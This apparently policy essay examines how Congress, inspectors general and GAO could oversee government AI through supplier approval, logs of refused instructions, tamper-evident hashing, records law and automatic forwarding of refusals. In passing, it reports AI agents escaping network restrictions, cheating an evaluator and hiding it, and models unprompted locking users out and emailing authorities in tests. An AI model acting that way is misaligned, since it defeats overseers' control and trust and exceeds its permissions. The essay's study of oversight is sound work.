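A change of supplier would be hard to hide under this scheme. If the approval named Claude, replacing it with Grok would require another law unless Congress had permitted the change in advance. Members debate and vote on bills in public, so people would usually learn of the change before it happened, although the details of a classified system might stay secret. Today members of Congress may have to ask for such information. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats asked the White House for a briefing on its chatbot contracts and record-keeping, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use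 to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026).

Retraining would be easier to conceal, because O'Keefe's examples do not put it clearly on either list. An agency could call it maintenance, particularly if the model had been refusing instructions by mistake. Congress could close this gap by requiring the agency to repeat the original refusal tests after any retraining and report the results. The exemption for testing creates another gap, since an agency might use a retrained model on real cases and call it a trial. O'Keefe recognises that danger and thinks careful drafting can deal with it.

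The scheme would not reveal that an aide had asked repeatedly, because the aide would be using an approved, unmodified system. Congress could learn about the repeated requests only from reports based on the system's logs.

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too gridlocked and knows too little about AI to judge these systems, and that its delays could weaken the government. To address the lack of expertise, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and secure computers for examining classified systems. O'Keefe also notes that Congress already takes a close interest in major defence purchases, and that early Congresses decided even soldiers' daily rations. But O'Keefe admits that more resources are unlikely to "wake Congress from its current slumber".

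Because the ban applies until Congress acts, a system for finding and prosecuting the president's opponents would stay illegal if Congress were gridlocked. Useful systems would also stay out of service, and an agency might be unable to replace a faulty model with a better one.

Models also change much faster than Congress passes laws. The State Department adopted GPT-4.1 in March 2026, and by early August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were available for government work, according to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. Congress could hardly pass a law for every new version, so it would probably permit agencies to install updates from the same developer. But a newer version can refuse less, as Anthropic disclosed about Mythos 5.1. Congress could still require agencies to report each update, along with the new version's results on the refusal tests. Members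 would then at least learn that the model had become more compliant, even if they were too slow to stop the update.

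## Keeping a record of declined instructions

If an aide keeps making the same improper request to an AI system, Congress can find out only if somebody has kept a copy of the requests. An ordinary system log may not include them, so agencies would need to keep fuller records of the requests the system refuses.

### What the record should contain

| Item | In the tax example | What an investigator could not tell without it |
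|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:10 | Whether the audits began before or after the refusal |
| Requester's role | White House aide | Whether the law let this person ask |
| System and version | Tax agent, version 3.2 | Whether a later version still refuses |
| Instruction | "Find the other party's donors and open audits of them" | What the aide wanted |
| Stated reason | White House staff may not request audits | Whether the refusal was a mistake |
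| What followed | A second AI system found the donors at 14:31, and a clerk opened 12 audits at 15:05 | Whether the refusal blocked anything |

The record has to quote the aide's instruction, because a summary such as "audit request declined" could equally describe a mistaken refusal to audit a charity. If the aide types "open audits of everyone on the attached list", the record has to include the list.

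The record should show whether the model refused the request or a filter blocked it, because the stated reason may not be the actual cause. Some agencies put a filter in front of a model, and the filter may block any request that contains a certain word.

Nobody can fill in the last row at 14:10, so the logging software has to add that information later. Putting it in a new entry that points back to the refusal means that nobody ever needs permission to edit an old entry.

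*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes similar records for important decisions at AI companies. Each would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The company would write most of the record before acting. If it logged an objection only afterwards, the record might show that it was heard but not that it could have changed anything.

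An agency could apply the same rule when it corrects a mistaken refusal. A manager who thought the tax agent had wrongly refused an audit would enter a name and a reason before anyone carried out the instruction.

### Following a task from one system to another

Suppose that after the refusal the aide gives a second AI system at the agency a public list of campaign donors and asks it to find the matching taxpayers. The system returns 40 names, which the aide sends to a clerk. The clerk opens 12 audits in the agency's case system that afternoon.

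The tax agent's log shows a refusal that apparently worked. The second system's log shows a routine comparison of two lists, and the case system shows 12 audits that look like any others. An investigator who saw only one of these records would not see that the refusal had been circumvented.

A shared identifier would connect the records. The agency could give the aide's task a number, such as T-5518, and set every system to reject work that arrives without one. A search for T-5518 would then return the refusal, the comparison and the audits. If each system uses its own numbering, investigators have to know which logs to ask for, then match entries by time, account and content.

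The aide could also start again under a new task number or get a colleague to do it. Investigators can still search by target, because nobody can audit the donors without entering their taxpayer numbers somewhere. If the agency normally audits one taxpayer in 200 each year, it would audit an average of 0.2 of these 40 donors annually, so twelve in one afternoon could hardly be a coincidence.

A refusal followed by success elsewhere may still be a legitimate correction. In that case investigators should find a manager's approval between the two.

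### Making the log tamper-evident

An administrator can defeat all of this by deleting the aide's request. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect the deletion but does not prevent it.

The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the text almost certainly gives a different one. The logging software works as follows:

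1. It writes the first entry of the day and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It copies that fingerprint into the second entry, then calculates a fingerprint for the second entry as a whole.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.
4. At the end of the day it sends the last fingerprint to an outside body, such as a court, which keeps it.

A simplified version is easy to check by hand. Each letter has the value of its place in the alphabet, from A = 1 to Z = 26, and an entry's total is the sum of its letters' values. Multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry's total and keeping the last three digits gives the new fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from 0.

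| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND FILE DONE | 103 | 7 × 0 + 103 = 103 | 103 |
| AUDIT DONORS REFUSED | 218 | 7 × 103 + 218 = 939 | 939 |
| DRAFT LETTER DONE | 167 | 7 × 939 + 167 = 6,740 | 740 |

The agency sends the final fingerprint, 740, to the court. Later an administrator changes DONORS to CHARITY, so that the refusal looks like a mistake. The second fingerprint becomes 938 and the third becomes 733. The administrator can replace both in the agency's log, which will then look consistent, but the court still has 740. Deleting the whole entry would give a final fingerprint of 888, which does not match 740 either.

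Someone could cheat this simplified version by rearranging letters. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce 64-character fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. People also can't work backwards from the fingerprint to the text, so an agency could lodge the fingerprint of a classified log without revealing its contents.

A mismatch proves that somebody altered or deleted an entry after the agency lodged the fingerprint, but the log can match and still be incomplete. If the software never recorded the aide's request, or an administrator removed the entry before the agency lodged the fingerprint, the agency would lodge 888 and every later check would succeed. If the agency lodges the fingerprint at midnight, an administrator has nearly ten hours to remove a request made at 14:10. Lodging every hour reduces that to 50 minutes.

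Separate counts can reveal that entries are missing from the log, but they cannot recover the text. If the program that receives requests numbers them before doing anything else, a log that jumps from 411 to 413 is missing an entry. A supplier that charges by use also keeps a count for its invoices.

### Keeping the AI system away from its own log

An AI system should not write the log of its own refusals. It might paraphrase an aide's instruction or leave out a refusal, and an agency that had retrained the system to serve the president could also train it to omit refusals. A system that can write to the log may be able to change existing entries too.

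A separate program, often called a gateway, can keep the record instead. It copies each request from the official before passing it to the model, and copies each reply on the way back. The model has no access to the copies.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. So even a log that an agent cannot tamper with is of little use until somebody reads it carefully.

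### Is a refused request a federal record?

The Federal Records Act of 1950 mainly determines whether a US agency has to keep a record of declined instructions. The act requires agencies to document their decisions and "essential transactions". It defines a federal record as information in any format that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business and preserves, or ought to preserve, as evidence of its activities or because the content is valuable. An agency may destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, but it can delete other information without one.

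Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued in August, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt, the text a user types, is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own system and staff either circulate it or use it for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. Research results that nobody uses are probably not records. The agency has not necessarily "received" text that stays only with an outside service such as ChatGPT or Claude.

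The memo does not mention refusals. Its examples of common uses are answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text, none of which involves an agent with the power to open an audit.

The case for keeping the aide's request as a record seems stronger than the case against, at least when an official instructs an agent to act. An agency could argue that the request is not a record because nothing came of it and nobody circulated it or relied on the reply, much like research that an employee abandons. But the aide had already decided that the agency should audit the donors and was trying to make it do so. The memo also requires agencies' record-keeping policies to allow "proper scrutiny by the Congress" and to protect the rights of people affected by the government, and the donors are among them. The case for keeping a request is much weaker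 when a chatbot declines to answer a clerk's question.

The National Archives leaves the decision mainly to each agency. FedScoop describes the line between personal convenience and a federal record as open to many interpretations.

The memo also emphasizes sharing. The Archives expects that employees will often make records by sharing something with somebody, as the aide would have done by emailing the instruction to a human auditor. If the aide types the same sentence into a private chat with an agent, it reaches nobody else. Replacing the auditor with an agent could therefore remove a likely record as well as a witness.

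Some agencies may log everything their employees do with AI. The Archives calls such a log an audit trail and says that keeping one does not make it a federal record. The log becomes a federal record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. The memo gives the example of a security department that suspects an employee of misusing resources. The aide's request could gain legal protection in the same way, but only if an investigator heard about it before the agency deleted the log. Some AI products also let individual users switch off the audit trail.

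Even a federal record may not last long. An agency can destroy a "transitory" record as soon as it no longer needs it. A record is transitory if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. A prosecution can come much later, as in South Korea, where prosecutors charged Colonel Cho about 20 months after the night of martial law.

The guidance may be more useful when an agency retrains a model to stop it from refusing. An unmodified commercial model is not a federal record, but software can become one if the agency modifies it so much that the code is unique. The agency might therefore have to keep the retrained version, although retraining changes a model's numerical settings, which may not count as new code.

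Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Some states have broader rules. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* tells state employees that any AI interaction in the course of their duties is a public record, even on a personal account. North Carolina's retention rules cover records of prompts, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Under either state's rule, the tax agent's refusal would matter much less.

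The European Union's AI Act includes logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, but these have been delayed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe the delay in *Regulating AI Agents* and point out that an AI agent is not necessarily a high-risk system under the act.

### The White House and the President's chatbot

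The aide's own files are covered by a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made the official records of presidents public property and requires the White House to preserve them. If the aide drafted the list of donors with a White House chatbot, that conversation would fall under this act. The tax agency's copy of the later request would fall under the Federal Records Act, if it counted as a record.

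On 1 April 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 act violates the separation of powers and creates a "permanent and burdensome regime" of regulation by Congress, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*. The White House said it would follow its own preservation policy. Staff no longer had to keep text messages unless these were the only record of official decision-making, which broke with the practice of every earlier president, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). The broadcaster KTVZ reports that staff must also keep messages that are the sole record of government action or that contain unique information.

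If the White House applied this looser policy to chatbot requests, an aide might still have to keep a refused request. The aide could say that it records no decision or action, but it might well contain information that exists nowhere else.

In May, Judge John Bates found that the act was probably constitutional and ordered White House staff to obey it, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026). American Oversight, one of the groups that brought the case, says in *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026) that the order binds the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, among others.

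The administration appealed. Dollard and Abufarha (2026) report in *American Historical Association v. Trump* that the trial court paused most of the case but left the order in force. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) describes the administration as claiming that White House papers belong to Trump. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the appeals judges pressed the administration's lawyer at the 16 October hearing on how far a president's authority over his papers extends.

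Later that month, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked how the White House was applying the act to AI. Garcia had already reminded 40 agencies in August to preserve their records, including messages on the app Signal, according to the House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Agencies Not Destroy Records* (2026).

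In their letter to Trump, Raskin and Garcia cited reports that he had spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 talking to the chatbot Grok. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia argued that what Trump and his staff type into chatbots, and the answers they get, are presidential records.

They requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the White House's rules for keeping such material, its contracts with AI suppliers, its security measures and the systems it uses to detect violations. They also asked about past incidents in which a chatbot had raised concerns. Those incidents could include refusals, although FedScoop's account of the letter doesn't mention any. FedScoop reported no White House reply when it covered the letter on 29 October. As members of the minority, the two could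 not compel a briefing.

### Logging all government use of AI

Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of the government's use of AI and designate the logs as federal records. This would stop an agency from treating the aide's refused request as a personal note and deleting it. Forethought thinks such a rule is achievable because members can add it to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year.

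A log of refusals alone would be smaller but would miss most of what investigators need. It would include the tax agent's refusal at 14:10 but not the second system's help at 14:31. It would also omit every improper request that a model carried out, and in tests, models helped with most attempts to grab power.

Designating the logs as federal records would leave two gaps. Congress would have to set a minimum storage period, because agencies might otherwise classify many entries as transitory. It would also have to deal separately with logs from the White House's own chatbots, which would be presidential records.

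Storage would probably not cost much. Suppose 100,000 employees each send 50 requests a day, and each exchange runs to 5,000 characters. At roughly one byte per character, that is 25 gigabytes a day, or about six terabytes over a year of 250 working days, which would fit on a single large hard drive. Agents that open files and use other software could easily produce a hundred times as much, but a large agency could still store it.

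Reading the logs would cost far more. If the systems refused 0.5% of those five million daily requests, the agency would have 25,000 refusals a day. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each could review 96 in an eight-hour day, so the agency would need about 260 reviewers. Forethought proposes having other AI systems search the records for suspicious behaviour. It argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and create records automatically. But an AI reviewer based on the same model as the tax agent may share its blind spots.

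A complete log of the tax agent's work would also be a security risk, because a hacker could steal many taxpayers' private details from one place. The gateway could reduce the risk by storing each file's number instead of its contents. Forethought also concedes that its rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and takes that seriously because a democracy has to keep up with foreign rivals.

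Comprehensive logging is a greater threat to employees than to the occasional aide. The log would include every clumsy draft and embarrassing question. A manager could search it for anyone who had asked a chatbot how to contact an inspector general, and an administration could use it to look for disloyal staff. The Archives' own example of a log that becomes a federal record involves an investigation of an employee.

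Agencies could limit this by storing names separately, requiring two officials to approve any search that reveals them, and recording each search in the tamper-evident log. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only an outside supervisor see the names of people who object to a decision, so that junior staff can object without being punished. They would allow a record's contents to be kept secret, but never its existence.

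Deleting ordinary requests after 30 days and keeping only refusals would also protect staff, because there would be less material to search. But if an aide waited 31 days after a refusal and another model then accepted the request, the record of that second request would eventually be deleted. Unless somebody had noticed it in time, an investigator would have only the refusal and nothing to compare it with.

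Officials who know about the log may avoid it. The aide could use a personal account, which would defeat the log entirely, or telephone a human auditor. A call would leave no text, but the auditor would at least know about the order.

Agencies' existing paperwork on AI gives some reason to doubt that they would keep good records of refusals. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had documents describing how staff had tested the data for one of five AI uses, and no testing documents for the other four (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Managers said they had carried out the checks but had not made documenting them a priority. In some cases the IRS had not yet assessed the risks either (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be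 improved*).

The IRS's written policy already called for processes to document its AI uses and track them centrally. Outsiders cannot easily check how well the agency does so. Of its 126 active uses in June 2025, 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were still research and development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS accepted the inspector general's recommendations and promised that by November 2026 it would finish its impact assessments for the high-impact uses already in operation.

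These findings come from only five cases and concern checks on data, not logs of instructions. A gateway would copy the aide's words automatically, regardless of managers' attitudes to paperwork. But people would still have to write down why they had overruled a refusal, and somebody would have to connect the refusal to the audits that followed. Those entries are the most likely to be missing at an agency where staff do the work but don't document it.

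## Reporting refusals to inspectors general and legislatures

Even a complete log does little to restrain the White House if only the tax agency's own staff read it. Someone who does not work for the aide has to learn that the tax agent declined the request. In the United States, the obvious candidates are the agency's inspector general and Congress, and they could learn of it in three ways.

With inspection on request, the agency keeps the log and overseers ask to see it. An inspector general might request a random sample of 200 refusals each quarter, or a committee might request everything typed from White House accounts in March. With automatic forwarding, software sends certain refusals to the overseer as they happen, without anyone at the agency having to agree. With reporting by the model, the AI system sends a message when it judges a request serious enough, much as a human whistleblower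 would.

| | Who decides whether the overseer learns of a refusal? | How could the White House prevent it? | What is the main drawback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on request | The overseer who asks and the officials who hand over the log | Have the agency refuse or delay | Overseers have to know what to ask for |
| Automatic forwarding | Whoever wrote the forwarding rule | Change the rule or dismiss the recipient | Many false alarms |
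| Reporting by the model | The model | Retrain the model or block its messages | False accusations, and secrets sent to the wrong people |

The research agenda published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI includes questions about several variants. Government AI might give designated committees live updates or comply automatically with congressional subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. A separate AI system might audit the executive's systems without revealing sensitive information. Automatic compliance would stop agency lawyers from stalling, but also from objecting to a subpoena that is far too broad.

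### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two kinds of legislative oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations themselves by examining a sample of an agency's actions. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, then respond to the complaints. As Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators rationally prefer alarms because patrols take a lot of resources, and legislators on patrol spend most of their time where nothing is wrong.

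"Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms" distinguishes oversight in which legislators look for problems themselves (police patrols) from oversight that relies on others to report them (fire alarms). Inspecting records of AI refusals on request is a police patrol. Fire alarms normally need a victim to complain, and a refused instruction has no victim. Automatically forwarding refusals to inspectors general and legislatures would alert them without a complaint.

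But citizens complain only when they care enough to take the trouble, which filters out many trivial cases. Software that forwards refusals automatically sends mistaken ones as readily as correct ones, so someone has to sort them afterwards, which brings back some of the work of a patrol. A model that reports on its own initiative is also a fire alarm, but it does the sorting itself, so much depends on its judgment.

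### When a model contacts the authorities

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model contacted outsiders although nobody had asked it to. Testers gave it tools such as a command line, showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and included an instruction like "take initiative". The model frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it worked for a fictional drug company whose managers planned to falsify clinical trial results, and it tried to email the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general.

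Anthropic had not intended Claude to act as a whistleblower, and few customers give a model both such broad access and instructions to act so boldly. Later in 2025 the software developer Theo Browne published SnitchBench, a test in which models from several companies, not just Anthropic, reported a fictional firm's fraud.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between model families in how often agents reported suspected misconduct. Agents were much more likely to report when told to act morally, and less likely when given a complicated task, more tools or a detailed workflow. An AI agent that handles tax cases by a fixed procedure would therefore probably be among the least likely to report.

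*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling whistleblowing by AI. Claude may still refuse, raise concerns with the user, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has set up. The document accepts that an AI system might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else.

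These reasons are especially strong in government. A model sees only the files it has access to, so it may mistake an undercover operation or a training exercise for a crime. A hostile intelligence service could plant forged documents to provoke a false report. An agency that feared its AI might email a newspaper would also be unlikely to use it for secret work.

Some legislators already treat unprompted behaviour as a security problem. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. It would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million to disclose, among other things, times when their models evaded safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions". A model's unprompted email to an inspector general could well count as such an action.

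An authorised channel avoids much of this difficulty. If Congress or the agency decides in advance which requests go to the inspector general, the model doesn't have to choose between its user and an outsider.

### A reporting duty that already exists

Section 7217 of the US tax code, which Congress passed in 1998, already requires IRS employees to report the kind of request that the aide makes. The provision's origins go back to the Watergate scandal, when Nixon discussed using the IRS against people on his "enemies list", according to Hussein (2026), in *Democrats urge IRS watchdog to find out why a top lawyer*.

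*Internal Revenue Code § 7217* (2023) bars the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet-level officials from asking any IRS officer or employee, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The ban does not cover the attorney general. An IRS officer or employee who receives a forbidden request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Failing to report it is punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

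If an AI agent refuses the aide's typed request and no employee reads the exchange, nobody has a duty to report it, because the agent is neither an officer nor an employee. The ban also refers to requests made to an officer or employee, so the aide's lawyer could argue that typing the request to a machine breaks no law.

A prosecutor could reply that the ban covers indirect requests, and that asking an agent that opens cases for human auditors amounts to asking the auditors. This argument is weaker if the agent would have carried out the whole audit without them. Courts also tend to resolve genuine doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

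People may still come under the duty later. An administrator who finds the request in a log might have to report it, although reading about a request may not count as receiving it. The clerk who opened 12 audits after the aide sent a list of names had to report the request, because the clerk received it from a White House employee and it was for audits of particular taxpayers. An aide who gets around the agent's refusal therefore triggers the duty by going through a person, but perhaps not by going only through other machines.

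Congress could close the gap by extending the ban to requests made to any automated system the IRS uses and making a named official responsible for reporting them. A request should still trigger the duty to report, whether the system refuses or obeys it.

This rule would be unusually easy to automate because it depends mainly on who is asking. Software could forward every audit request from a White House account without working out the aide's motive. Some of these would be false alarms. For example, the law lets White House staff pass on a taxpayer's own written request.

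The aide might avoid the software by having the attorney general ask. Public Citizen's *Letter re 26 U.S.C. § 7217* (2026) argues that this would still be illegal if the request really came from the president. The advocacy group was writing about President Trump's $10 billion lawsuit against the IRS. The Justice Department was considering settling the suit by having the agency drop audits of him, and Public Citizen warned that IRS employees could face prosecution if they complied without reporting it. The two sides reached a settlement that protected Trump, his family and his businesses from tax scrutiny, but a federal judge struck it down in July.

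A case much like the invented one happened the same month. Ken Kies lost his post as acting chief counsel of the IRS after refusing White House demands to take part in tax audits and warning that they would break this law, according to three unnamed people quoted by Bogage (2026) in *Top US tax lawyer forced out after White House clash*. Two unnamed administration officials blamed his temperament. Kies declined to comment.

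More than a dozen Democratic senators asked the acting inspector general to investigate. In their letter, which Hussein quotes, they wrote "If recent reporting is accurate", so they were relying on newspapers. It was still unclear which audits had worried Kies. Under Section 7217, reports go to the inspector general and nobody has to tell Congress, so a report could exist without the senators knowing.

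### How many refusals would reviewers have to read?

Few laws are as easy to automate as section 7217. For most improper requests, software would have to rely on the AI system's refusals, and unlawful instructions are probably very rare. Suppose 100 of every million instructions officials type are unlawful. As in the earlier example, the AI system refuses 90% of the unlawful instructions and 2% of the lawful ones. A second AI system then screens the refusals, keeping 95% of the correct ones and 1% of the mistaken ones.

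| | Unlawful instructions | Lawful instructions | Share that is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Declined by the AI system | 90 | 19,998 | 1 in 223 |
| Kept by the second screen | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

Without the screen, an inspector general would receive 20,088 refusals. One reviewer spending five minutes on each would need about 209 eight-hour days. With the screen, the inspector general would receive about 285, or three days' work. Fourteen or fifteen of the 100 unlawful instructions would not reach the reviewer, because the AI system would carry out ten of them and the screen would discard its refusals of four or five more.

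A million instructions is not many for a large agency. The agency in the earlier storage example handled five million a day, so it would need about 15 full-time reviewers with the screen and more than 1,000 without it.

The calculation assumes that the screen catches nearly all of the first system's mistakes, which it may not do if both use the same model. If the screen passed on 20% of the mistaken refusals instead of 1%, the inspector general would receive about 4,085 refusals, and only 2% would involve an unlawful instruction. Buying the screen from a different developer would therefore be worth some expense.

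The share of instructions that are unlawful matters even more. If only one instruction in a million were unlawful, about 1 in 235 screened refusals would be a true case. Reviewers who see more than 200 false alarms for every true case are likely to start skimming. Forwarding works best for narrow categories in which improper requests are more common or easier to recognise, such as orders to investigate a named politician.

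False alarms also affect officials who made lawful requests. An inspector general would learn that an official had asked for something that sounded suspicious, and the official might have to explain it. To avoid that, staff could stop using the AI system for sensitive but proper work.

### The Ukraine complaint

Human whistleblowers have used a channel much like automatic forwarding, in which a complaint goes to an inspector general and Congress must be told by a deadline. In a July 2019 phone call, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. On 12 August an intelligence officer filed a complaint about the request with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. The officer had not heard the call and relied on information from more than half a dozen officials.

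Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, who by law had seven days to pass an urgent complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, and he did not pass it on.

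On 9 September Atkinson wrote to the committees that a complaint existed, without disclosing its contents. The House committee publicly demanded the complaint and issued a subpoena, and the administration handed it over on 25 September. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later.

The complaint reached Congress only because Atkinson persisted when the official above him withheld it. Software that copied the complaint to the committees at the same time would have removed that obstacle. The episode also shows that Congress needs little information to start asking questions. Atkinson's letter did not describe the call, but it led to the disclosure within about two weeks.

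The complaint also depended on several officials who had listened to the call or heard about it and were worried enough to tell a colleague. If a president gave a similar task to an AI agent and it refused, a forwarded record of the refusal might have to replace all of those officials' accounts.

### Dismissing the recipient

In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law required. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

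The notice rule can delay an inspector general's dismissal by a month and make the president explain it, but it cannot prevent the dismissal. An inspector general who expects to be fired for acting on a forwarded refusal may decide that the refusal was a false alarm. Because so many forwarded refusals are false alarms, that decision would be hard to disprove.

Lawfare cites the mass dismissals as one reason to doubt that American institutions are ready for more AI in the executive branch. The scholars ask whether watchdogs can see enough of what the executive does and stay independent of the president as the Supreme Court gives presidents more control over their subordinates. They also ask whether inspectors general and GAO have the powers and technical skill to oversee AI.

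Sending a legislative committee a copy of each refusal forwarded to the inspector general would help, because a president can replace the inspector general with somebody who ignores the refusals but cannot recall copies the committee has already received.

### When agencies refuse to hand over records

GAO, which works for Congress, is better protected because its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss him. But its auditors mostly have to request access from agencies, and in 2026 several agencies refused or ignored them.

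The audit concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led in early 2025. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GAO spent 18 months trying to find out what data DOGE's teams could access at six agencies. GAO established that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but not how much access they had.

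The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's requests for information about that access. The top lawyer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration questioned whether GAO could carry out an audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. Three other agencies, the Education Department and two financial regulators, withheld some answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its legal right to the records and that it had routinely obtained similar information.

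GAO had the same trouble in another review of DOGE. According to MeriTalk, auditors asked 25 agencies for records. Nine supplied them, six said they had no relevant staff, and ten gave nothing or answered too late. The Washington Post reviewed emails in which a health department lawyer told GAO that the department's position had not changed and that it wanted to "close out the engagement".

Inspections worked where agencies cooperated. The Treasury bureau that makes the government's payments gave GAO documents showing that it had implemented five of the 14 security controls the auditors checked. An IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board told Congress in April 2025 about alleged misconduct by DOGE staff. GAO examined the sign-in records and found no sign that the DOGE team had used its accounts between 16 April and 25 July. That period began two days after the worker's disclosure,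 so the finding cannot settle what happened earlier, but it shows that sign-in records can help clear people as well as implicate them.

None of these audits was about AI refusals, but an agency that will not tell auditors who had access to a database is unlikely to give them a log of what the White House asked its AI to do. GAO can sue for records, but in 2002 a judge dismissed its suit over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and GAO did not appeal.

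Automatic forwarding avoids this kind of standoff because the overseer receives the refusal before anyone can object. An agency could still switch the forwarding off, but the overseer would notice more easily if the software also sent a daily count of refusals, even when the count was zero. A missing count would then suggest that the forwarding had stopped.

### Telling a legislature within 72 hours

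Malik and colleagues propose a deadline for telling legislators about autonomous cyber weapons, which can start attacks without a person approving each one. The proposal does not cover AI refusals, but reporting them would pose the same problem of getting secret information about a particular event to a legislature quickly.

Under the proposal, a government that authorised such a weapon for an offensive operation would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. The notice would confirm who was responsible for the weapon and that somebody had weighed the expected harm against the military purpose. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, but not include the underlying classified evidence.

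A ministry could satisfy such a rule with an empty form letter, so the committee would be able to question privately the staff who had reviewed the weapon. Malik and colleagues argue that several people would find it hard to keep a false account consistent under questioning. They describe this as a mix of the two kinds of oversight, with the notice as the fire alarm and the questioning as a short patrol. They know of no direct test of this idea with classified material.

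Five of the six existing oversight bodies examined have some legal right to secret information and can meet in private, which at first looked encouraging.

| Body | Legal access to secrets | What stands in the way of a notice about one current operation |
|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The prime minister has to agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Nothing for covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |
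| Germany's parliamentary control panel | Yes, though the government can refuse | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Australia's joint intelligence committee | Yes | The law excludes past, current and proposed operations |
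| India's defence committee | No | It gets only what the ministry volunteers |

At most one of the six, the American pair of committees, could lawfully receive the 72-hour notice today, and only for some operations. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a political bargain in which governments gave legislators access to secrets on the understanding that legislators would not interfere in particular operations. The laws that granted this access often exclude those operations.

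To check their reading of the statutes, the researchers had three copies of a language model classify the six bodies independently. The copies agreed on 30 of 36 points, and all three classified only the American committees as able to receive such a notice. They matched the researchers' ratings exactly only 53% of the time, mostly because the copies gave lower ratings. Agreement among copies of one model is also weaker support than agreement among three lawyers.

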